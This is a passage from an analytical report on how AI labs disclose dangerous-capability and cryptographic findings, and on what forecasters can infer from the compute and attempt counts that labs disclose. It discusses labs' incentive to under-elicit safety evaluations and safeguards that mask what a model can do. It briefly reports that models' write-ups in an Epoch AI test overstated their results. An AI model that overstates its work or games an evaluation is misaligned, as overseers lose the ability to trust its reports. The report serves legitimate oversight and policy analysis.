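In the cases so far, disclosing more could have embarrassed a lab or reduced its advantage over competitors, but it would not have harmed anyone else. Full disclosure is riskier when a model finds a weakness in encryption or can help somebody make a weapon. Labs have good reason to withhold details of such results, but outsiders then have to decide how far to trust a claim they cannot check. Labs may also have an incentive to get a low score rather than a high one on tests for dangerous abilities.

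### Anthropic's lattice papers

Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST, the US standards agency, has published replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that should withstand quantum attacks. Two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

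On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, produced with unreleased Claude models. One presents a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice the two standards use, and the other three strengthen the case for a slower alternative. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publishing the papers, and that it published them so that other researchers could check them.

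A newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The panel concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Even against the weakest versions, the number of quantum operations needed would have more than 300 digits. The panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

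Others could check the panel's conclusion independently. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits worked from the published papers and agreed that the attack does not threaten the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change was more likely to expose their data than the attack. NIST (2026) also remained confident in its standards. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

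One of Anthropic's findings was harder to check. The company said it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on the slower alternative. CIRG took this, together with the three supportive papers, as "meaningful evidence" that the alternative is secure. But how much a failed search shows depends on the effort behind it. If Claude worked on a system for a month and found nothing, the system's users would have some reason for confidence, but an afternoon's work would tell them very little. The panel therefore urged labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each. Mathematicians wanted the same facts about OpenAI's failed problems, although here the failures are welcome because they suggest the systems are secure.

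Anthropic had given some of this information in July, for two earlier findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic also stated that the model had taken about 60 hours, working as several agents, and described a human researcher's part in the result. Outsiders could check the HAWK attack by generating a new key and seeing whether the code recovered it. The AES result was harder to check because the attack still required an impossible amount of work, so nobody could test it by recovering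 a key.

### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Two days after the lattice papers, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some current cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists eight companies that backed the faster switch.

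On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name any algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

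| Claim | What outsiders could examine | Who vouched for it |
|---|---|---|
| The lattice attack does not break current standards | Papers, proofs and cost estimates | CIRG, Trail of Bits and NIST |
| Some cryptography in use has a newly found weakness | Nothing | The two companies, three US agencies and Britain's cybersecurity agency |
| The weakness is not an immediate threat | Nothing | The same companies and agencies |
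| The two companies found weaknesses separately | Nothing | The two companies |

British support was the most explicit. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse also said the centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and referred questions about the discoverer to the NSA. Martin does not report whether British experts had reproduced the result. If they had only read the American account, their support adds less evidence than an independent check would.

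NIST's statement doesn't help on this point. It refers to results "reported by Anthropic". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this seems to mean the published lattice papers. The eight companies endorsed the faster switch, but that doesn't confirm the discovery. The two labs' schedules for migrating their own systems are better evidence. Both labs moved the date from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and would make little sense if they doubted their findings.

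Even readers who fully believe the companies can learn little from the statement about what their models can do. The companies credited the discoveries to researchers testing models, which leaves open whether a model found a weakness alone or helped an expert who already had the main idea. They did not disclose the number of attempts, the compute used or a list of the systems that survived. Two labs succeeded separately, which suggests that such findings are within reach of several leading models, but this evidence would be weaker if one lab had heard a rumour about the other's success.

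Outsiders can sometimes verify a claim like this without learning the method. They could create a new key pair, give the lab the public key and ask it to recover the private one. If the lab succeeded, it would prove that it could break the system. This test only works if the attack is practical to run. The companies have said there is no immediate threat, which suggests that their attack may not be. In that case, someone would have to check the mathematics instead.

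People guessed which algorithms were affected even though their names were withheld. The NSA's guidance told operators which encryption methods to remove. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptographic software, inferred from this guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family, were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Valsorda admitted to reading between the lines. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing much the same from a reliable source, and the head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA, an older system, was also affected. Soghoian worried that these hints would lead organisations to rush upgrades that take important systems offline.

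There was a case for naming the affected systems, since defenders would have known what to replace first and a capable attacker could read the NSA's guidance as easily as Valsorda did. But an official confirmation would have told attackers exactly where to look. Knowing that a solution exists is also valuable. In September, for example, a rumour led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on the Millennium problems. The companies had already revealed that much by confirming that the weaknesses exist.

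Because labs may withhold their strongest attacks, the ones they publish aren't necessarily the best they have found. Valsorda took comfort from the lattice papers because they suggested that the labs had examined the new standards and that "this is the best they found", but three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were holding some attacks back. Both companies explicitly said the withheld findings do not affect the new standards, and both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is a better reason for confidence.

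### When a lab benefits from a low score

Before releasing a model, the leading labs test whether it could help somebody build a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer networks or do other serious harm. Under most companies' safety policies, the company must add safeguards or delay the release if the model scores high. The company therefore has a reason to accept a low score, whereas for a product launch it has good reason to keep trying for a higher one.

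How hard the testers try makes a large difference. Elicitation is the effort made, by prompting, tools or training, to bring out a model's best performance. If testers give a model one attempt and no tools, they may find that it cannot do something that an attacker with a debugger and a week to spare could easily get it to do. Scores on several tests of hacking and programming have risen sharply once researchers improved the conditions:

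| Test | Earlier score | Later score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles | 29% | 95% | Newer models, better prompts, tools and repeated attempts |
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow tasks | 0.05 | 1.00 | Tools and repeated attempts |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption tasks | 0.24 | 0.76 | Tools and repeated attempts |
| SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-4 | 2.7% | 28.3% | Harness |

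The first row compares a Google DeepMind safety evaluation from early 2024 with *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Palisade. Palisade used a simple harness, but it also tested later models than Google's Gemini 1.0 family, so elicitation accounts for only part of the rise. Another team had reached 72% between the two studies. The CyberSecEval figures come from Google's *Project Naptime* (Glazunov and Brand, 2024), which gave models a debugger, a way to run code and a tool for browsing the program under attack. Meta had published the original scores only two months before, so better models can explain little of the difference.

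The last row gives the clearest comparison because the model stayed the same. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports these figures. OpenAI used the benchmark to track whether models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and warned that a poor harness or faulty test problems could lead it to underestimate a model. A safety team that had tested GPT-4 with the weakest harness would have missed about nine-tenths of the problems the model could solve with the best one.

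A model's score also depends on its compute budget. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had models attack simulated networks, and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no special skill from the person running the model. A report that gives the score at 10 million tokens without stating the budget would mislead readers about what an attacker could do for ten times the money.

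None of these cases shows that anyone kept a score low on purpose. Good elicitation takes time and skill, and safety teams often have to finish before a fixed launch date. But a company that stops improving its harness once the score looks reassuring will underestimate its model's capabilities, whether or not it means to.

The number of attempts matters even when every run fails. A few failures do not prove that a model is incapable, but a longer clean record does limit how high its success rate can be:

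| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

At the rate in the right-hand column, that many failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. If a company reports only that its model "failed," readers can't tell which row applies. The table assumes that the attempts were independent and the testers used the model as well as an attacker would.

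Allowing unlimited attempts can overstate the danger, though. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked and can easily discard 99 failures, so the chance of at least one success in many attempts is often the relevant figure for hacking. Somebody who asks for 100 versions of a laboratory procedure cannot tell which one is right without trying them, and each trial takes time, materials and skill. The success rate on a single attempt is therefore usually closer to what matters for biology. A company should report both figures and explain which one its decision relied on.

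### The STREAM reporting standard

In 2025, researchers from several AI policy and safety organisations proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, initially in chemistry and biology (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025). They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They compare the standard to CONSORT, which medical researchers use to report randomised trials. Like CONSORT, it covers how well a test is reported, so a company can follow it perfectly and still have run a poor test.

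Under STREAM, a report on a model must identify the exact version tested, describe the elicitation in enough detail for readers to judge it, and state which safeguards were active during the test. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score badly on a biology test because it declines to answer, so its score is a poor measure of what it knows. Somebody who found a way around the refusals would have a much more capable assistant than the report suggests. STREAM cites earlier work that found companies reporting scores only for models with safeguards already in place.

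The company must also give representative statistics such as the mean and maximum, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions. These items would have exposed most of the gaps in the table of hacking tests. If a report gives a mean of 5% and a maximum of 40% over 50 runs, readers can see that the model is unreliable but occasionally dangerous. The summary checklist has no separate item for inference compute, although a good description of elicitation would include it.

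A score also needs something to compare it with. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions about laboratory work correctly. If specialists get 40%, the model may give a novice expert-level help, but if they get 90%, it may make too many mistakes to be trusted. The specialists' score depends on who they are and how hard they tried. Students who spent five minutes on each question without the internet would score lower than experts with a day and a library, so a company could make its model look safer by comparing it with the experts.

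If a company uses a human baseline, STREAM requires it to describe the people, how it recruited and motivated them, and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, the company has to explain why and offer another comparison. Some reports have claimed that a model was above the human average without defining the level of expertise that average represented.

Companies must also say what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they preregistered the conditions that would prove their conclusion wrong. This is probably the best protection against companies repeatedly moving their danger thresholds as their models improve.

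Some of these details could help someone misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. The public then learns that the third party has seen the withheld details and what it thought of them.

### Disclosures required by law

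The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring the facts that outsiders lack. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report with all the relevant evaluation results. The report must describe how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and how its scores compare with human baselines. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

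Requiring random samples is clever because it stops a company from choosing five harmless failures. Five samples are still too few to reliably reveal something rare, though the AI Office can ask for more. If 5% of a model's runs succeed, there is a 77% chance that all five samples will be failures.

Under the code, companies should also avoid under-elicitation, including by adjusting inference compute. The code does not require a table of attempts, failures and compute for each task. A separate form for the AI Office includes a benchmark figure for inference computation, which helps to estimate energy use but would not show how much compute a company used on a particular test. The public receives at most a summary, from which companies may remove sensitive details.

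California's SB 53 (2025) puts more weight on publication. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not specifically require them to disclose the number of attempts, the failed runs or the inference compute, so a company could comply with a paragraph stating that its model had not reached a dangerous level.

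The US federal arrangement is the hardest to assess. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies have to report any of these figures.

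| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | AI Office, with a summary for the public where needed | The public, with redactions | The US government |
| Attempts per task | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | Unknown |
| Failed runs | All relevant results and random samples | No specific requirement | Unknown |
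| Inference compute per test | Only as part of describing the elicitation | No specific requirement | Unknown |

Most of these duties begin when a company releases a model, but the companies made their cryptographic discoveries with models they had not yet released, and OpenAI made many of its mathematical discoveries the same way. SB 53 partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary is confidential, and a new theorem would not normally appear in it. None of these rules requires a lab to disclose how many problems it tried before it announced a breakthrough.

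### What to publish and what to share in confidence

For most dangerous-capability tests, companies can give readers the facts they need without helping an attacker. A terrorist gains nothing from learning that a model completed a task in 3 of 200 runs, at $50 a run, with a stated harness and no active safeguards. An attacker could, however, use the test questions, the model's answers and any prompt that got past the safeguards. Companies should therefore publish the model version, the budget, the number of attempts and successes, and the human comparison, and give the questions, answers and prompts to a regulator or an auditor.

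The cryptographic findings are a harder case because even the cost could be useful to an attacker. If Anthropic or OpenAI revealed that a public model had found a weakness in one night for $500, many people would start looking for it. The companies could reasonably keep the amount of compute and number of attempts confidential at first. But they could have stated publicly whether experts had supplied the main ideas, and whether anyone outside the companies and the government had checked the mathematics, without telling an attacker where to look.

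A statement from whoever receives the confidential material should be specific too. Whitehouse's assurance that the discovery was valid would have been more useful with an explanation of whether British experts had reproduced the result, read the proof or relied on the Americans. The statement should also list what the reviewers did not see, because an auditor who has checked one successful run can't vouch for a success rate.

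Who receives the material also matters. The NSA has the expertise to judge a cryptographic finding, but it also breaks codes, so it may benefit if a weakness stays secret. Soghoian, who says much of the cryptographic community mistrusts the agency, wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss the briefings, with NIST speaking for the government. That would be better, provided the cryptographers agree to protect the details an attacker could use.

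Events seem to be moving away from disclosure. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already stopped the labs' research on AI and cryptography, and wanted a "first look" at any future findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes the rules as still under consideration, and mentions security clearances for sensitive work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the situation to a secret regulatory regime. If one agency decides both what labs may study and what they may reveal, outsiders will not be able to tell whether a model found nothing or the agency suppressed its findings.

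Confidential material should also have a date for review. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, so the method may have to stay secret even longer. A lab could disclose the attempts, the compute and the human contribution much sooner. While the record is sealed, the lab could publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the file. Outsiders could later use the code to confirm that the lab had not rewritten its account.

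## What forecasters can infer from disclosed compute and attempts

Forecasters try to estimate how soon AI will be able to do new kinds of work. When labs withhold the compute or the number of attempts behind a result, forecasters have to guess, and a wrong guess affects everything they calculate from it. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed enough about its training compute to show that many outside guesses had been wrong.

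### Anthropic's training compute

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the state of the art. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan gave most of the credit to better algorithms. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, though labs would still need a lot of compute for experiments and synthetic data.

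Labs usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that publishing the figures had a drawback but thought the subject had become too important for secrecy. The disclosure also makes Anthropic look good, since the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. But it doesn't seem to be mere advertising, because Anthropic used it to argue for a stricter legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would cover more of its own models.

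Outside guesses about training compute could be far off. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thought the true figure might be a quarter of that. This correction also changed Nesov's estimates of the models' size and of how many chips Anthropic had needed, because both depended on the same guess. Nesov added that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

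### An estimate three times too large

Forecasters use training compute to work out how much of AI's progress comes from better algorithms, which let a lab reach the same performance with less compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a natural way to measure this. Forecasters estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match a new model, then divide that by the compute the new model actually used.

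Suppose a forecaster believes a lab used 3 × 10²⁵ operations for its 2025 model and 18 × 10²⁵ for its 2026 model. The 2026 model performs as well as the 2025 methods would have with 12 times the 2025 compute. The table gives compute in units of 10²⁵ operations, and all numbers are invented.

| | 2025 model | 2026 model | Needed with 2025 methods | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's estimates | 3 | 18 | 36 | 2 times |
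| Only the 2026 estimate is three times too large | 3 | 6 | 36 | 6 times |
| Both estimates are three times too large | 1 | 6 | 12 | 2 times |

The forecaster thinks that six times as much compute and a doubling in efficiency produced the twelvefold improvement. If only the 2026 compute estimate is wrong, compute may have just doubled, and algorithms would then account for the remaining sixfold gain. But if the estimates for both years were off by the same factor, the errors cancel and the forecaster's estimate of algorithmic progress was right. Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ applies to the 2026 models, so it doesn't settle whether forecasters should also correct their older estimates.

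If compute and algorithms both keep improving at their past rates, the error is harmless, because the total is a factor of 12 a year in every row. It matters if either rate changes. Suppose a chip shortage or a treaty holds training compute constant for two years. Algorithms that double efficiency each year would then give a fourfold improvement, while algorithms that multiply it by six would give a 36-fold one. A forecaster who trusted the high compute estimate would expect the shortage to slow AI down much more than it would.

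On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 28% of the progress in the first row and 72% in the second. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60% or 80% for the real share.

Even with an exact compute figure, forecasters can't tell how much a lab's new methods would help if compute stayed constant, because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a lab's new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at the new model's scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the previous year's scale. The lower number is the right one for a period of constant compute. Only the lab can test its methods at the smaller scale, and Davidson wants companies to publish the results.

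Researchers who train the models themselves don't have this problem. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using public designs and datasets from different years, with compute fixed at 10¹⁹ operations. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, 10²⁶ operations is ten million times as much compute as they used, and they warn that data quality may matter less for large models.

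A lab also has to explain what its figure includes. Epoch AI points out that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Labs now also use large amounts of compute for later training and for generating synthetic data, which regulators' counts often leave out. Anthropic's figure includes later training, according to the forum user backslashN, who cites a clarification on Twitter.

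Errors in compute estimates also affect assessments of risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed legal compute thresholds by the end of 2028. If outsiders overestimate compute by a factor of three, a model they place at 2 × 10²⁶ operations is actually below the 10²⁶ threshold. backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would fail if a dangerous model needed less compute than the agreements' designers had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that a model as good as Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods.

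### Loss curves with rival explanations

Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which in November had published the pretraining loss for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it receives any further training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

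One possible explanation for the fall is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, because the gains from a backlog would end once it was used up, while a feedback loop might keep producing them. If OpenAI disclosed the compute behind each of the 13 models, forecasters could at least see how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

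Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. 机器之心 reports Anthropic figures in which three successive Claude Sonnet models have the same loss, 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A forecaster who had only the loss would have concluded that Claude did not improve between June 2024 and February 2025.

The same figures show how far public models lag behind internal ones. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the index in November, while its best internal model scored 186.3. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates from a METR graph that the index has recently risen by 29 points a year. At that rate, a forecaster who saw only the released models would have been about three months behind.

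### Ten solved problems, with 20 or 500 tried

Suppose a lab announces that its model has solved ten open problems. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is strong and solves half of all such problems, and a 50% chance that it is weak and solves one in 50. The forecaster also thinks the lab tried either 20 problems or 500, with equal probability.

A strong model that tries 20 problems will solve exactly 10 of them 17.6% of the time. A weak model that tries 500 will solve exactly 10 12.6% of the time. The other two combinations almost never give 10, because a strong model would solve about 250 out of 500 and a weak one would probably solve none out of 20. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is strong is now 17.6 ÷ (17.6 + 12.6), or 58%.

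| What the forecaster knows | Chance that the model is strong | Expected solutions to the next 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 26 |
| Ten solved | 58% | 30 |
| Ten solved out of 20 | Almost 100% | 50 |
| Ten solved out of 500 | Almost 0% | 2 |

The model will solve either about 50 problems or about 2, so the forecast of 30 is bound to be far off. The announcement of ten solutions has barely changed the forecaster's opinion about which outcome is more likely, but the number of problems tried settles it.

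Real forecasters have to consider every number of attempted problems between 20 and 500, and many beyond. OpenAI's October figure of about 4,000 problems largely removed that uncertainty for one model. With so many problems, chance could shift the measured success rate of 9% by only about one percentage point. Forecasters still don't know whether the next problems will be as hard as those 4,000.

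### Cost per success over time

A first success shows that a model can do something if somebody spends enough on inference compute. Whether people will widely use the model for that kind of work depends on the price. Suppose a lab's first success costs $1 million, and a human expert would charge $5,000 for the same work. The cost has to fall by a factor of 200 to match the expert's price. That will take almost eight years if the cost halves every year, but a little over two if it falls by 90% a year. A forecaster who knows only that the model succeeded can't work out the starting cost or how fast it will fall.

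First Proof's June and October batches give a rough trend in the cost per solved problem. OpenAI's models cost about $23 for each problem they solved in June and about $5 in October, a fall of more than three-quarters in four months. However, the problems were different, and two points make a weak trend. OpenAI's $2,000 figure for its ten August results is hard to compare with these because it may leave out the cost of failures.

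Forecasters also have to compare models tested on similar budgets. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that raising an agent's compute limit changes both its score and how fast the frontier appears to move. If testers allow $10 a task in January and $100 in December, scores may rise even if the models have not improved.

### Fifty physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) gives forecasters both the number of problems attempted and the cost. The test consists of 50 unpublished calculations collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Five models worked alone, with standard harnesses, web search and no hints. They had no spending limit, but for most tasks the researchers counted any run longer than eight hours as a failure.

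| Model | Solved out of 50 | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $312 | $14.84 |

The costs use each company's standard prices. (The researchers actually paid less for GLM because they had a subscription.)

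DeepSeek cost the least per solved problem but failed on 23 of the 50. A physicist who didn't already know the answers would have to find those failures, and an expert's time costs far more than the dollar saved on each solution. Forecasters who want to predict whether a model will be widely used therefore need the success rate as well as the cost per success.

Chandra and colleagues ran each model on the full set only once. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, so its true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to almost 100%. The attempts were also not entirely independent. GLM solved five more problems without web search than with it, largely because with search it made a sign error early in a series of linked problems.

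The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found errors in the human solutions, and Astra was right each time. Some experts had used AI to help solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked to a model's developer.

Astra scored 98% on what the researchers call "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. They had advised the experts to publish important results instead of contributing them as problems. They also note that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics and still seem poor at choosing interesting problems. A forecaster can reasonably expect physicists to hand over a lot of calculation to AI soon, but the score is much weaker evidence about when AI will produce new theories.

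### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October 2026, tested something closer to original research. Two models had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results and would have misled a forecaster who read nothing else. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence that they could invent one.

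This test is valuable because it compares the models with a real human achievement. METR (2026) found that most benchmarks for improving AI training algorithms have no human baseline, or have one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work. Still, the test covers only one training method, and the models might have done better or worse on another.

### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast a month later. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer.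 He also cited METR's assessment, after three months inside Anthropic, that AI was already speeding up the company's work.

The number of attempts matters more for forecasting AI research than for judging the theorems. A lab can discard failed proofs cheaply because Lean identifies the correct one, but testing an idea about AI training may require an expensive experiment. Suppose each experiment costs $100,000. If half the model's ideas work, each success costs $200,000 on average, but if one in 50 works, it costs $5 million. A low success rate could therefore slow AI research a great deal even if it hardly slows mathematics.

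Forecasters who see the same announcements still disagree. In a November debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge, because either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

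For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical announcements, so the answers don't measure how much those announcements changed anyone's mind.

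### The case for relying on trends

A sceptic could reply that forecasters don't need all these details, because trends across many benchmarks already show how fast AI is improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from many tests into one scale without assuming anything about training compute. An error in one score has little effect on such a scale. For example, if one benchmark out of 40 overstates a model's score by ten points, a simple average rises by a quarter of a point.

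Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier scores on four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, the best fit had separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The analysis did not require knowing how many problems any lab had tried.

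Public trends can help explain events inside a lab. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that Anthropic's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had done the same in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later, a less dramatic explanation than AI agents speeding up their own development.

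This argument is strong when the question is how fast scores will rise or how many results a lab will announce. A lab that solved ten problems can expect to solve about ten more if it attempts the same number again, whether that number is 20 or 500. But trends are less useful for predicting how reliable a model will be for a customer, or what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Some errors also affect every benchmark at once. If labs spend more on inference each year, all their scores may rise together, and averaging the scores won't remove the effect. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, and those three concentrate on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

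Forecasters also have to choose between trends. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's internal index differs from Epoch AI's public one, but his best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks. When dprkay redrew METR's graph of the internal index, the data fitted quite well with a jump at the arrival of the larger Mythos models, followed by somewhat faster progress. Outsiders could not test this explanation properly because METR had not been free to share most of the underlying data.

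### Evidence that disclosure improves forecasts

Probability theory gives one reason to expect better forecasts when a lab discloses how many problems it tried. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. In the example of the ten solved problems, a forecaster who doesn't know how many the lab tried should give a 30% chance that the model will solve the next one. The expected Brier score is then 0.21, and it falls to 0.15 once the lab discloses the number. This improvement is certain only on average, and only if the forecaster's assumptions are right. Somebody who treats a list of easy problems as typical of hard ones could forecast worse after learning the number tried.

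OpenAI's o3 offers a little practical evidence. The announced FrontierMath score of 25% was 15 percentage points too high as a forecast for the released model, but OpenAI also published a lower score that matched the released model's result almost exactly.

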